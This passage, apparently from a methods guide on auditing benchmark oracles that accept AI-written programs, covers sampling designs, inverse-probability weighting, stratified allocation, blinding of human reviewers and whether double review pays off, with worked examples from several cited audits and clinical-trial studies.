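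The overlap between two searches gives a rough idea of how much both missed. In the AtCoder study, the other four agents found 459 of the 589 wrong programs that Codex found, or 78%. If they found the same share of all wrong programs, their total of 776 implies that there are about 996, of which the five agents together missed 90. This calculation assumes that the searches are independent, but a fault that one agent finds hard to expose is probably hard for the others too, so the true number is likely to be higher.

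### Combining a search with a random sample

A search doesn't provide an estimate of u, but a random sample of the unflagged programs can. In the 2025 study, 594 patches passed both the developers' tests and PatchDiff. If the researchers had read a random sample of 59 and found no errors, they could have claimed with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the 594 were wrong, or at most about 29 patches. An auditor can still read a larger share of the suspicious programs than of the rest if the estimate weights each group in proportion to its size.

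The auditor can also reverse the order, first drawing a random sample from all the accepted programs and then running the search on each sampled program. Reviewers receive the code and any failing inputs, and decide whether each failure violates the written standard. Random selection keeps the sample representative, and the search raises the chance that reviewers catch a wrong program (t in the earlier formula). This finds fewer errors than searching the whole list, but it gives the auditor evidence about the programs that passed.

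If the auditors add the new tests to the oracle, they need a fresh random sample to measure its precision. The new tests catch the errors that prompted them, so the revised oracle would look more precise on the old programs than on new ones.

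## Which programs should be drawn for review?

The share of correct programs in the sample is a valid estimate of the whole list's precision only if every accepted program had the same chance of selection. Auditors often have good reasons to select programs unequally. They may want to include every model or every problem, or to review more of the programs that look suspicious. The unweighted share then estimates a different quantity, and the auditor needs weights to estimate the precision.

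### What each kind of sample estimates

| Sample | What the unweighted share of correct programs estimates |
|---|---|
| Simple random | Precision over the whole list |
| The same fraction of each stratum | Precision over the whole list, usually with a slightly smaller error |
| The same number from each model | The average of the models' precisions, in which a model with 3 accepted programs counts as much as one with 89 |
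| One program from each problem | The average of the problems' precisions |
| Extra suspicious programs | A figure that is usually below the precision, by an amount that depends on how many suspicious programs the auditor chose to read |

A benchmark's users can use an average over problems to judge how far to trust the oracle on a typical problem, but that average isn't the precision and can differ greatly from it.

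Suppose half of a benchmark's problems are easy and half are hard. Each easy problem has 12 accepted programs, of which 98% are correct on average, and each hard problem has 2, of which 80% are correct. An auditor who reads one program per problem will find, on average, that (98% + 80%)/2 = 89% are correct. But six in every seven accepted programs are on easy problems, so the precision is

(12 × 98% + 2 × 80%) / 14 = 95.4%

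With 115 reviews, the 95% margin around the 89% is about 5.5 points. A typical interval would therefore end at 94.5% and exclude the true precision.

### CONCUR's two coverage rules

Huang and colleagues write in their results that their sample of 115 programs covers "all models and problems", but in their audit protocol they write that it covers all models and "problem categories". The difference matters because CONCUR has exactly 115 problems, so 115 reviews can cover every problem only if each problem gets one review, as in the example above.

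Under that rule, ignoring the requirement about models, a program that is the only accepted one for its problem is certain to be in the sample. If all 23 models solved a problem, each of their programs has a 1 in 23 chance of being drawn. The rule about categories could make the chances much closer to equal.

The requirement about models also affects the draw. The weakest model, Mistral 7B, has only 3 accepted programs, and a simple random sample of 115 would miss all three 64% of the time. Such a sample would include all 23 models only about 1% of the time. Unless the researchers were very lucky, they must have favored the weaker models' programs in some way.

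The paper reports an unweighted precision of 106/115 (92.2%). If accepted programs are less often correct on hard problems, as seems likely, reviewing one program per problem would make this figure too low. That is only a guess, since the nine wrong programs may have come from problems that most models solved. The paper doesn't give the number of accepted programs for each problem or say which problems the nine errors came from, so readers can't calculate a weighted figure from it.

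### Weighting by the chance of selection

Let πᵢ be the inclusion probability of program i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the program is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The inverse-probability estimate of precision is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

where N is the number of accepted programs and the sum runs over the reviewed ones. Program i adds yᵢ/πᵢ to the sum with probability πᵢ and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is yᵢ. The expected sum is therefore the number of correct programs on the list. In the example, each reviewed program from an easy problem had a 1 in 12 chance of selection and counts 12 times, while each one from a hard problem counts twice. This gives 95.4% on average.

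Many auditors divide by Σ 1/πᵢ instead of N. This version, called the Hájek estimator, is slightly biased in small samples but usually varies less, and it can't exceed 100%.

The method requires every program to have a known, non-zero probability of selection. If a program had no chance of selection, no weight can make the sample represent it. Complicated rules, such as redrawing until every model appears, make the probabilities hard to work out by hand. The auditor can instead estimate them by simulating the selection procedure many thousands of times and counting how often it picks each program.

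The same weights make a suspicion-based sample usable. In the PatchDiff study, the researchers read 77 of 260 suspicious patches and found 22 incorrect. Suppose they had also read 59 of the 594 patches that neither search step had singled out, and found one incorrect. The unweighted share of incorrect patches would be 23 of 136, or 17%. With weights, each suspicious patch in the sample counts 3.4 times and each of the others 10.1 times, which gives about 84 incorrect patches. Adding another 23 that only the developers' tests had shown to be incorrect brings the total to about 107 of 877, or 12%.

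One error found among the unsuspicious patches would add ten incorrect patches to the estimate. The smaller the share of a group an auditor reads, the more each error found in it changes the estimate, so reading very few of the patches that look safe is risky.

### How many programs to read from each group

In a stratified sample, the auditor draws a random sample from each group and weights each group's result by its share of the list. Stratum h has N_h programs, of which the auditor reads n_h, and its weight is W_h = N_h/N. The estimate is Σ W_h θ̂_h. When each n_h is a small part of its stratum, the variance is about

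Σ W_h² θ_h(1 − θ_h) / n_h

For a fixed number of reviews, this is smallest when

n_h ∝ W_h √(θ_h(1 − θ_h))

Neyman allocation assigns more reviews to larger groups and to groups with a more even mix of correct and wrong programs. A group whose programs are nearly all correct needs fewer reviews than a more evenly mixed group of the same size.

Applied to the easy and hard problems above, the formulas give these standard errors for 115 reviews, provided that the auditor weights the results.

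| Division of 115 reviews | Easy problems | Hard problems | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 99 | about 16 | 1.95 points |
| Proportional to size | 99 | 16 | 1.86 points |
| Equal | 57 or 58 | 57 or 58 | 1.75 points |
| Neyman | 78 | 37 | 1.65 points |

Drawing one program per problem divides the sample equally among problems, which is more precise here than a simple random sample. Covering every problem is therefore a good design, as long as the auditor applies the weights. Its drawback is that a single program gives no information about how much programs on the same problem vary, so the auditor has to combine similar problems to estimate the standard error. Drawing two programs per group would avoid this.

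Equal division can also waste many reviews. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 exam questions, of which 80.5% were correct. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence, which put most answers in one or two groups, and repeated each audit 5,000 times. With 200 reviews, the typical error was 4.56 points when they divided the reviews equally, 2.46 points when they divided them in proportion to group size, and 2.41 points with Neyman allocation. A simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points.

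Neyman allocation requires the precision of each group, which the auditor is trying to estimate. Those simulations used the true values, so the 2.41 is a best case. Even then, it hardly improves on proportional allocation, which doesn't require these values and is the safer default.

When groups probably differ a lot, a pilot can supply rough values. Choi and colleagues describe a pilot with ten reviews per group. If X of m pilot answers are correct, they estimate the group's precision as (X + ½)/(m + 1), so ten correct answers out of ten give 95.5% instead of 100%, and the group still gets some of the later reviews. The final estimate for each group adds the number of correct answers in the pilot to an estimate for the rest of the group based only on the later reviews. Pooling the two stages would bias the result, because the pilot's results determined how many reviews came later.

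### Programs that share a problem or a model

Reviewers save time by drawing a few problems and reading several programs for each, since they need to learn each task only once. But programs for the same problem tend to be right or wrong together, because the same gap in the oracle affects them all.

If reviewers read m programs from each chosen problem, and ρ is the correlation between the correctness of two programs from the same problem, n reviews are worth only about

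n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a ρ of 0.2, 115 reviews of five programs from each of 23 problems are worth about 64.

A simple random sample from the whole list needs no such correction if the aim is to estimate precision over that list. The correction is needed to apply the result to new problems. CONCUR's problems include 24 families, each with an original problem and three variants, so even a sample with one program per problem can include four programs from the same family. If ρ within a family is 0.3, the 115 reviews give about as much information about new problems of the same kind as 66 independent reviews would.

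Models raise the same issue. If one model tends to end its threads too early, ten of its programs may provide little more information about other models than one would. An auditor who wants to generalize to future models has a sample of 23 models, however many programs the reviewers read.

### KernelAudit's 120 records

Li, Song and colleagues (2026) published a stratified audit in *KernelAudit* with enough detail to recalculate its results. They studied GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors and do work such as multiplying matrices. Using 716 kernels from seven collections, they tested six of the oracles that developers use to decide which AI-written kernels to accept.

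They first built a stricter automatic audit. It compares a kernel's output with a reference on varied inputs, looks for forbidden use of existing libraries, and checks whether the reported running time covers all the work. One test for library use replaces the result of a library call with random noise. If the kernel's output changes, the kernel depends on that call. The audit marks each kernel as pass, fail or inconclusive.

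Li and colleagues then drew 120 of the 716 kernels, which people reviewed without seeing the automatic verdicts. They grouped the kernels by verdict and collection into 18 strata and drew at least two from each. The sample contained 45 of the 149 passes, 45 of the 318 fails and 30 of the 249 inconclusive cases. Five of the strata show how much the inclusion probabilities varied.

| Automatic verdict | Collection | Kernels | Reviewed | Judged defective | Inclusion probability |
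|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | AI-CUDA-Engineer | 91 | 26 | 0 | 28.6% |
| Fail | AI-CUDA-Engineer | 107 | 14 | 12 | 13.1% |
| Fail | robust-kbench | 3 | 2 | 1 | 66.7% |
| Inconclusive | CUDA-L1 | 162 | 19 | 11 | 11.7% |
| Inconclusive | AI-CUDA-Engineer | 31 | 3 | 2 | 9.7% |

The reviewers judged 51 of the 120 kernels defective, or 42.5%. Weighting all 18 strata by size gives 51.9% for the full set of 716. The unweighted share is too low because the sample included 30% of the kernels that passed but only 13% of the others.

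After the draw, the researchers revised some automatic verdicts, and the totals became 172 passes, 397 fails and 147 inconclusive cases. They kept the original strata for the weights, which is correct because a later verdict can't change the chance a kernel had of being drawn.

For the intervals, Li and colleagues simulated labels for the kernels that nobody had reviewed:

1. For each stratum, draw a plausible set of probabilities for the labels "defective", "clean" and "unknown", based on the reviewed kernels plus half an imaginary kernel for each label.
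2. Use those probabilities to give every unreviewed kernel in the stratum a random label.
3. Calculate the result for the completed set of 716.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of results.

This method avoids the zero-width intervals of the textbook formula because even a stratum with no defects adds uncertainty. It also accounts for the share of each stratum that people reviewed. However, the imaginary kernels strongly affect the results in tiny strata. In one stratum of 15 kernels, the reviewers read two and found both defective. The point estimate treats all 15 as defective, while the simulation gives each of the other 13 an average chance of only 71% of being defective. This probably explains why all six estimates in the next table lie in the upper half of their intervals.

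The table shows the share of accepted kernels that were defective, for the two main collections and without the inconclusive cases.

| Oracle | Automatic audit | Human review, weighted | 95% interval for human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA-Agent | 56.1% | 44.2% | 29.9% to 50.0% |
| KernelBench | 69.8% | 49.7% | 33.3% to 53.3% |
| KernelGYM | 70.8% | 51.6% | 37.4% to 56.8% |
| robust-kbench | 69.7% | 46.1% | 28.5% to 50.5% |
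| DeepReinforce | 64.8% | 50.6% | 36.7% to 57.3% |
| MusaCoder | 59.3% | 50.6% | 35.5% to 55.4% |

Measured against the human labels, the six oracles have a precision of only about 48% to 56%, which is a clear reason to doubt their acceptances. The intervals are too wide to rank the oracles, because only 73 of the 120 reviews covered the two main collections, and fewer still covered kernels that a given oracle had accepted.

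The human figures are 8.7 to 23.6 points below the automatic ones, partly because the reviewers applied different rules. The automatic audit requires a kernel to do its main computation itself, whereas the reviewers allowed a library to do it if the kernel's author had declared this. In one handwritten kernel, library code took 99.6% of the measured processor time. The automatic audit failed this kernel, but both reviewers passed it because its description declared the library work.

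In the revised verdicts, the automatic audit failed 54 of the 120 kernels. The reviewers judged 13 of these clean, and Li and colleagues attribute seven of these conflicts to differences between the two sides' rules. Either side could be wrong in the others. The original instructions for the two main collections did not ban library use outright, so the reviewers' rule seems closer to what the models were asked to do. Under the stricter rule, the shares would probably be closer to the automatic ones.

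Sampling the inconclusive cases was also worthwhile because it let the researchers estimate the defective share of all accepted kernels directly. For KernelBench, the estimate was 47.0% by the reviewers' rule. Without those reviews, they could only have given bounds of 60.1% to 74.0%, by counting every unresolved kernel first as clean and then as defective.

### Paired and unpaired samples

An auditor comparing two ways of writing programs can draw a separate sample for each, or draw pairs of programs that solve the same task. Wu, Wang and Fan (2026) did both in *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*. In their benchmark, models write programs that simulate electricity networks, and the oracle accepts a program if it runs and returns the expected number. Two power engineers then judged whether the accepted programs had performed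 the requested analysis. They could fail a program for running an alternating-current calculation when the task asked for direct current, even if its answer was close enough for the oracle to accept.

The researchers compared two methods that let a model repair its program after an error. The full method also supplies selected documentation and further help with repairs. The unpaired part of the audit included 400 accepted programs that ten open-weight models had written with the full method, and 150 from the simpler method. Each stratum was a combination of model size and task type.

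The smallest models supplied 15% of the 400 programs but only 2% of the full list, and 43% of their accepted programs were wrong. Across all models, the unweighted share of wrong programs was 22.4%. The weighted share was 18.5%, which gives a precision of 81.5%.

For the paired part, Wu and colleagues drew 170 of the 2,106 combinations of model and task for which the oracle had accepted a program from each method. Of the programs from the simpler method, 34.1% were wrong, compared with 12.4% of those from the full method. The difference is 21.8 percentage points, with an interval of 14.7 to 28.8.

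Pairing makes the comparison less noisy because both programs face the same task. Two independent samples would have needed about 260 programs each to estimate the difference equally well. However, the paired sample leaves out every task on which only one method produced an accepted program, and those tasks are probably harder. Its 87.6% precision for the full method therefore shouldn't replace the 81.5% from the unpaired sample.

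The pooled difference also depends on the mix of models. The researchers added 50 pairs from the strongest models, as planned, which brought that group to 100 of the 170 pairs. The difference in that group was 12.0 points, compared with 27.5 and 46.7 in the two weaker groups. The pooled difference in the original 120 pairs was about 25.8 points.

Reviewing only the programs flagged by automatic checks would have missed about a tenth of the errors that the audit found. The checks flagged 332 of the 610 accepted programs in the unpaired samples, which included 60 from commercial models. The reviewers also examined the other 278, which contained 14 of the 143 programs they finally ruled wrong.

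Wu and colleagues also sampled 100 programs that had run but returned the wrong number. Eight had done the right analysis but presented the result badly, and three had been given an ambiguous task. The researchers don't use these counts to correct any accuracy figure, because the sample doesn't represent the rejected programs in their true proportions.

### Using machine verdicts on every program

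KernelAudit's strata use an automatic verdict on every kernel to make a small human sample more informative. Prediction-powered inference, introduced earlier as a way to save reviewers' time, uses a language model's verdicts after the draw. In its general form, the estimate is

θ̂ = ȳ + λ(ĝ_rest − ĝ_sample)

Here ȳ is the share of reviewed programs that people confirm as correct, and ĝ_rest and ĝ_sample are the shares that the model accepts among the unreviewed and reviewed programs. If the model accepts a larger share of the unreviewed programs than of the reviewed ones, the sample probably contained too many incorrect programs by chance, so the estimate moves up. Both shares have the same expected value in a random sample, so a λ fixed in advance causes no bias, even if the model is poor.

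The choice of λ affects the precision of the estimate. Let s be the chance that the model accepts a correct program, t the chance that it rejects a wrong one, and q its overall acceptance rate. From the variance formula that Chen and colleagues derive, the best value is

λ = (1 − n/N) × θ(1 − θ)(s + t − 1) / (q(1 − q))

and the squared correlation between the human and model verdicts, which determines the gain, is

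ρ² = θ(1 − θ)(s + t − 1)² / (q(1 − q))

As θ approaches 100%, the numerator goes to zero, but the denominator does not unless the model accepts every correct program. The table shows the effect for a model that accepts 95% of correct programs and rejects 70% of wrong ones, with 115 of 829 programs reviewed.

| True precision | Share of the model's rejections that are right | ρ² | 115 reviews are worth |
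|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 0.45 | 188 |
| 90% | 61% | 0.37 | 170 |
| 95% | 42% | 0.27 | 149 |
| 98% | 22% | 0.14 | 131 |
| 99% | 12% | 0.08 | 123 |

The model is equally good in every row. But when nearly all programs are correct, most of its rejections are false alarms, and its verdicts are little help in identifying the wrong programs.

The simplest version of the method sets λ to 1, which can increase the standard error here. At 98% precision, human review alone would give a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Setting λ to 1 raises it to 2.3, and the best value, about 0.19, lowers it only to 1.2. An auditor would also have to estimate the best λ from a sample containing about two wrong programs.

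An auditor who has the model's verdicts before drawing the sample can use them better by treating the programs it rejects as a separate stratum. At 98% precision, this model would reject about 52 of the 829 programs. Neyman allocation would assign about 30 of the 115 reviews to those and 85 to the rest, and the weighted estimate would be about as precise as one from 220 ordinary reviews, instead of 131. This calculation assumes that the auditor can guess the error rates in advance. The 85 reviews of accepted programs would often find no errors, so the auditor would need an interval that allows for errors the sample could have missed.

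## Should reviewers work blind, and are two better than one?

After drawing the sample, an auditor has to decide what the reviewers will see and how many of them will read each program. Both decisions affect t, the chance that the review catches a wrong program. They take little effort to get right before the reviewing starts. Afterwards it may be too late, since *Blinding in Clinical Trials* warns that no analysis can reliably remove bias from a lack of blinding once the data are collected.

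### What an auditor can hide

| Hidden from reviewers | Bias this prevents |
|---|---|
| The model that wrote the program | Reviewers may trust a model with a good reputation and search a weak model's programs harder |
| The oracle's verdict | Reviewers may stop looking early if they know that a program has passed |
| The stratum | Reviewers may look harder at programs from a "suspicious" group, which makes t differ between groups and distorts the weighted estimate |
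| The other reviewer's label | The second reviewer may follow the first, so that two labels are worth little more than one |
| The study's hypothesis | Reviewers may settle doubtful cases in favour of the expected result |

Hiding which model wrote each program matters most when an audit compares models. Suppose that 90% of the accepted programs from each of two models are correct. If reviewers catch 80% of the wrong programs from a model they distrust and 60% of those from a model they admire, the audit will report a precision of 92% for the first model and 94% for the second. Knowing the grader's verdict is more likely to affect reviews of all models equally, which preserves the models' ranking but makes the overall precision estimate too high.

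Reviewers can also influence each other after they have handed in their labels. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (2024) describes how the organisers of a 2022 AI conference randomly assigned reviewers and papers to named or anonymous discussions. Final decisions were closer to the senior reviewers' scores when the participants could see each other's names. If a professor and a student review the same programs, the auditor may want to hide who gave which label until the two reviewers have settled their disagreements.

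### Why a sample of accepted programs reveals the verdict

If every program in the sample has passed the oracle, reviewers who know how the auditor drew the sample also know each program's verdict, even if the form omits it. A benchmark's authors always know how the sample was drawn. METR hid the origin of each patch but told its maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader.

The remedy is to mix in programs that the oracle rejected. In *CoSec*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) did the equivalent for a benchmark that tests whether AI agents leak private information between online communities. They sampled 192 test runs, including both runs that their software had flagged as leaks and runs that it had not, and two annotators judged each run without seeing the software's verdict. In that sample, 93.8% of the flagged runs were real leaks, and the software had missed none.

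For CONCUR, adding one rejected program for every accepted one would have doubled the work. Adding fewer takes less work but doesn't hide the grader's verdicts as well. If a fifth of the programs are rejects, a reviewer who assumes that the grader passed every program will be right 80% of the time.

The rejected programs also have to look plausible, because reviewers can tell immediately that a program that doesn't compile was rejected. An auditor can draw only rejects that compile and run, but the labels then provide evidence only about such rejects. In either case, the rejects stay out of the precision estimate. Known-answer controls that contain a fault but pass the oracle are a partial substitute for rejects, because they give reviewers a reason not to rely on the verdict, even though they don't hide it.

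Blinding can conflict with giving reviewers useful information. An input on which a program seems to fail helps a reviewer find the fault, but it also reveals that somebody already suspects the program. The auditor can collect one label before showing the input and another afterwards, and keep both.

### How to build a blind packet

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *When Figures Disagree with Text*, describe a procedure that an auditor of programs could copy almost unchanged. They asked six AI models to review 31 scientific papers, each with a known contradiction between a figure and the text. Two models, one of them from the original six, graded the 1,445 reviews and accepted 47 as having found the contradiction. Two of the researchers then judged 100 of the reviews by hand to check the grading.

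1. Before anyone labelled anything, the researchers fixed the strata: 20 accepted reviews, 50 near misses of two kinds, 15 that the graders couldn't resolve, and 15 that ignored the faulty figure or mentioned it without criticism.
2. They removed the name of the model, the experimental condition, the number of the run and the graders' verdict from every item.
3. They gave the items new identifiers in a scrambled order, so that neither the identifier nor the position in the file revealed the stratum.
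4. Each annotator received a separately shuffled file.
5. A hidden key recorded each item's true stratum and the size of the group it came from, which the researchers needed for weighting.
6. The scoring program refused to calculate any statistic until both files were complete and free of invalid codes.

The last step also prevents the early stopping described earlier.

Of the 19 accepted reviews that both annotators could decide, both confirmed only 10, or 52.6%. No rejected review was confirmed by both. The Wilson interval runs from 32% to 73%, so the precision of the grading is very uncertain, but it was clearly not close to 100%. Zhang and colleagues therefore call their grading lenient and do not treat its acceptance rate as a true detection rate.

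The packet could not hide the hypothesis from the annotators, because they had co-written the study. It's hard to say which way this would have biased them, since finding the grader too lenient would reflect badly on their method but support their claim that models seldom find such contradictions. Outside reviewers would have avoided this possible bias.

With programs, the auditor also has to remove clues to the model's identity from the code itself. File names, header comments and logs can identify the model, and so can habits such as writing long explanatory comments. Running every program through the same formatter removes some of these clues. Deleting all comments would remove more, but reviewers may need comments to follow the code, and they may also have to judge comments that misdescribe it.

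### A form that displayed the verdict

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) shows how hard it is to measure the damage from unblinded review afterwards. It asked four language models to recommend films, toys and businesses, and used one of the four to judge whether each recommended item existed in the catalogue. One annotator labelled 201 recommendations to test the judge. The labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, and Ravikumar acknowledges that this "anchors toward it", meaning that an annotator who sees an answer tends to stay close to it.

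In a second pass over 59 items with the verdict hidden, 94.9% of the labels were the same as before. Ravikumar gives two reasons why this figure does not measure anchoring. First, the form also listed eight catalogue entries that might match each recommendation, and only the first four were the same in both passes. All three changed labels involved entries that differed between the forms, so the test can't separate the effect of hiding the verdict from the effect of changing the list. Second, the test was too small, with only a 35% chance of detecting an effect of ten percentage points.

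Ravikumar had already discarded an earlier set of labels because of a subtler leak. In that round, the catalogue entries on the form came from the matching software under test. If the software had overlooked the right entry, the annotator never saw it, so the software's measured recall was exactly 100%. An audit of programs can have the same leak if reviewers see only the inputs that the oracle tried. They will then tend to confirm whatever the oracle confirmed, even if nobody tells them the verdict.

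Hiding the grader's verdict from reviewers is much easier than proving that showing it does no harm. A proper test of anchoring would show reviewers the verdict for a random half of the programs and change nothing else, but it would need far more wrong programs than most audits contain. If blind reviewers catch 70% of wrong programs and reviewers who know the verdict catch 60%, the researchers would need about 350 wrong programs in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and CONCUR's audit found only nine in total.

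### Blinded and unblinded assessors in clinical trials

Medicine has better evidence, because in some trials the same outcome was judged by two people, one who knew which treatment the patient had received and one who didn't. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) combined 21 such trials, with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required judgment, such as whether a wound had healed.

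An odds ratio divides the odds of failure under the new treatment by the odds under the comparison treatment. Unblinded assessors' odds ratios were on average 0.64 times those of blinded assessors, with a 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.96. At that average, an odds ratio of 0.80 from blinded assessors would be about 0.51 from unblinded ones, which makes the treatment look much more effective.

A few changed verdicts were enough to produce the bias. The two kinds of assessor agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial, and reclassifying a median of only 3% of patients would have removed the difference in the results. Most of the disagreement was therefore noise that did not bias the results, and the part that caused bias was small enough to go unnoticed.

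Unblinded assessors also recorded 26% fewer failures, 984 compared with 1,335. The gap was 35% among patients who received the new treatment and 18% among the others.

In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, however, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) found no average difference between trials that used blinded assessors and trials that did not. They suggest that blinding may matter less than people think, but that other differences between the trials, or too little data, could have hidden an effect. They still recommend blinding as a safeguard.

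Comparisons within a trial are more convincing because both assessors judge the same patients. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* also notes the risk of confounding in comparisons between trials, although it reports inconsistent results within cancer research. *The impact of blinding on trial results* rates the within-trial evidence on yes-or-no outcomes as moderate certainty and the between-trial evidence as low certainty.

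The type of outcome may also explain part of the conflict. According to *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, the average effect is close to zero in studies that group objective and subjective outcomes together. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found a ratio of 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, though the difference could be due to chance.

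The 36% exaggeration describes a comparison between two treatments, so it does not apply to an audit of precision, which usually estimates a single share. The missing failures are a closer parallel. Suppose blind reviewers catch 70% of wrong programs and reviewers who know the verdict catch 26% fewer, or about 52%. At a true precision of 92%, the blind reviewers would report 94.4% and the others 95.9%.

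That is only an illustration, because surgeons assessing a new operation may have stronger hopes than people reviewing programs. Benchmark authors do, however, have a reason to want their own oracle to look good. How much a reviewer's hopes can influence the verdict depends on the standard being applied. An input that makes a program return the wrong number is hard to dispute, while deciding whether two threads "interact properly" is closer to judging how well a wound is healing.

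### Author labels in code review

A study of how engineers react to labels on code is closer to the audit of programs. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) showed 447 Microsoft engineers the same four pieces of code. Randomly assigned labels described each author as junior or senior and as having used AI or not.

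The senior label raised ratings of the code by 0.15 and of its author's competence by 0.18, on scales built from questions whose answers had a standard deviation of 1. The AI label had no detectable effect, but the researchers didn't check whether participants had noticed it. An earlier study they cite found that reviewers who had not taken up AI themselves penalized its use, whereas 97.8% of the participants at Microsoft used AI to write code.

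In a benchmark audit, AI models wrote all the programs, so the label that matters is the model's name. The name may well affect reviewers as the seniority label did, since it tells them how good the author usually is. But these effects are small, and they are effects on ratings, not on verdicts of "correct" or "wrong". Seniority did not change the number of comments reviewers left, so the experiment gives no evidence that they overlooked more faults in senior engineers' code.

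Reviewers may also guess what the auditor has hidden. *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, by Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues, reports a field experiment at Google in which a browser extension hid authors' names from 300 engineers during 5,217 reviews. Asked afterwards who had written the code, the engineers named the right person in 77% of ordinary reviews, usually because they recognised the part of the codebase or the kind of change. They did so in only 5% of the reviews that the company assigned at random to check coding style.

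In an experiment by Murphy-Hill and colleagues, anonymous review took about as long as review by a control group that could see the names. Changes approved under anonymous review were no more likely to be reversed later than changes the same engineers approved before or after the experiment. Murphy-Hill and colleagues did not test whether anonymity reduced bias, which they say would probably take a larger study.

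Reviewers guess who wrote the work less often when they have no daily contact with the authors. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2017) reports that at three software conferences, between 74% and 90% of paper reviews contained no correct guess of any author. Audits probably resemble these cases and Google's random assignments more than ordinary work among colleagues. Still, a reviewer who has read forty programs from the same few models may begin to recognise them. An auditor can check for this by asking the reviewer to guess the model after labelling each program. With 23 models in equal numbers, random guesses would be right about 4% of the time.

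The Google engineers reported that anonymity made it harder to talk to the code's author. That isn't a drawback in an audit, because an auditor should not want reviewers to ask a model what its program was supposed to do.

### What a second reader adds in systematic reviews

Researchers who combine the results of medical studies must copy numbers out of each one, and they often assign two people to the task. In *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (2017), Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper looked for evidence that this helps and found only one direct comparison, based on 30 trials.

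One study compared two people who extracted the data independently with one person whose work a second person checked. Independent extraction produced fewer errors, by 21.7%. Mathes and colleagues call this figure a relative difference in one place and a risk difference in another, so its meaning is unclear. Independent extraction also took 49 minutes longer on average, and the combined medical results barely changed. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* describes the benefit of double extraction as small.

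Using an experienced reader did not remove the need for a second one. In another study that Mathes and colleagues summarise, the median error rate was between 24% and 26% whether people had minimal, moderate or substantial experience. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites a rate of about 30% for a single reader, regardless of experience.

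The comparison supports keeping the first reviewer's label hidden from the second. A checker who sees a completed form has the same problem as an annotator who sees a judge's verdict. The small effect on the final medical results is less relevant here, because copying errors can make a treatment look better or worse and may partly cancel, while missed faults in programs always make the estimated precision too high.

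### How to spend 230 reviews

CONCUR used 230 reviews to read 115 programs twice. Reading 230 programs once would have reduced sampling error, but a second reading catches faults that the first reviewer missed.

To compare the two designs, suppose that the true precision is 92%. Reviewers never reject a correct program, they miss faults independently of each other, and when they disagree an adjudicator always finds the right answer. If one reviewer catches a share t of the wrong programs, a pair catches

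1 − (1 − t)²

since a fault escapes only if both miss it. Let c be the share that the chosen design catches. The audit then reports an average precision of q = 1 − 0.08c, which is too high by 0.08(1 − c). With n programs in the sample, the total error (the root mean square error) is

√([0.08(1 − c)]² + q(1 − q)/n)

The first term is the squared bias from missed faults, and the second is the squared standard error from sampling. When t is 70%, single reviewers report an average precision of 94.4%, which is 2.4 points too high, with a standard error of 1.5 points. Pairs catch 91% of the wrong programs and report 92.7%. Their bias is 0.7 points, but their standard error is 2.4 points because they read half as many programs.

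| Wrong programs that one reviewer catches | Total error, 230 programs read once | Total error, 115 programs read twice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2 points | 3.0 points |
| 70% | 2.8 points | 2.5 points |
| 80% | 2.3 points | 2.5 points |
| 90% | 1.9 points | 2.5 points |

Pairs are slightly better at 70% and clearly worse at 90%. The two designs perform equally well at about 75%. Applying the finite-population correction for CONCUR's 829 programs lowers the errors but does not change which design is better in any row.

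Whether pairs of reviewers are better than single reviewers also depends on the total number of reviews, because more reviews reduce the sampling error but not the bias. When t is 70%, pairs are better only if the audit includes more than about 160 reviews. When t is 90%, that threshold rises to about 1,250.

An auditor who mainly wants examples of wrong programs, perhaps to repair the oracle, should prefer single reviews. When t is 70%, single reviews of 230 programs find about 13 wrong ones, whereas paired reviews of 115 programs find about 8. Single reviews find more at any value of t, because a second reading of a program finds fewer new faults than a first reading of another program.

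The results also depend on the assumption about correct programs. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of them, the total error at a t of 70% falls to 1.8 points for single reviews and stays at 2.5 for pairs. But single reviews do better only because the wrongful rejections happen to offset the missed faults. Adjudication removes nearly all such rejections from the pairs' labels, so pairs produce a more trustworthy list of errors even though their percentage is less accurate.

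The table leaves out the work of adjudication, which is small under these assumptions. At 70%, the pairs would disagree on about four of the 115 programs. Real reviewers would disagree more often because they also make mistakes about correct programs and read vague tasks differently.

### Faults that both reviewers miss

Two reviewers who work separately can still miss the same faults, because some faults are hard for everyone to spot. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, only 10% of the programmers shown the wrong assertion about common list elements noticed the error. At that rate, two programmers working separately would both miss it 81% of the time.

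Suppose that each reviewer catches 90% of the faults in three-quarters of the wrong programs, and only 10% in the remaining quarter. The average is still 70%. If misses were independent across all programs, a pair would miss 9% of the wrong ones. But here the pair misses

0.75 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.9² = 21%

Nearly all of these are the hard cases. The pairs' total error rises from 2.5 to 2.8 points, which eliminates their advantage over single reviews.

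| Chance that the second reviewer also misses a fault the first has missed | Total error for pairs, t = 70% |
|---|---|
| 30% (independent) | 2.5 points |
| 50% | 2.6 points |
| 70% | 2.8 points |
| 100% | 3.2 points |

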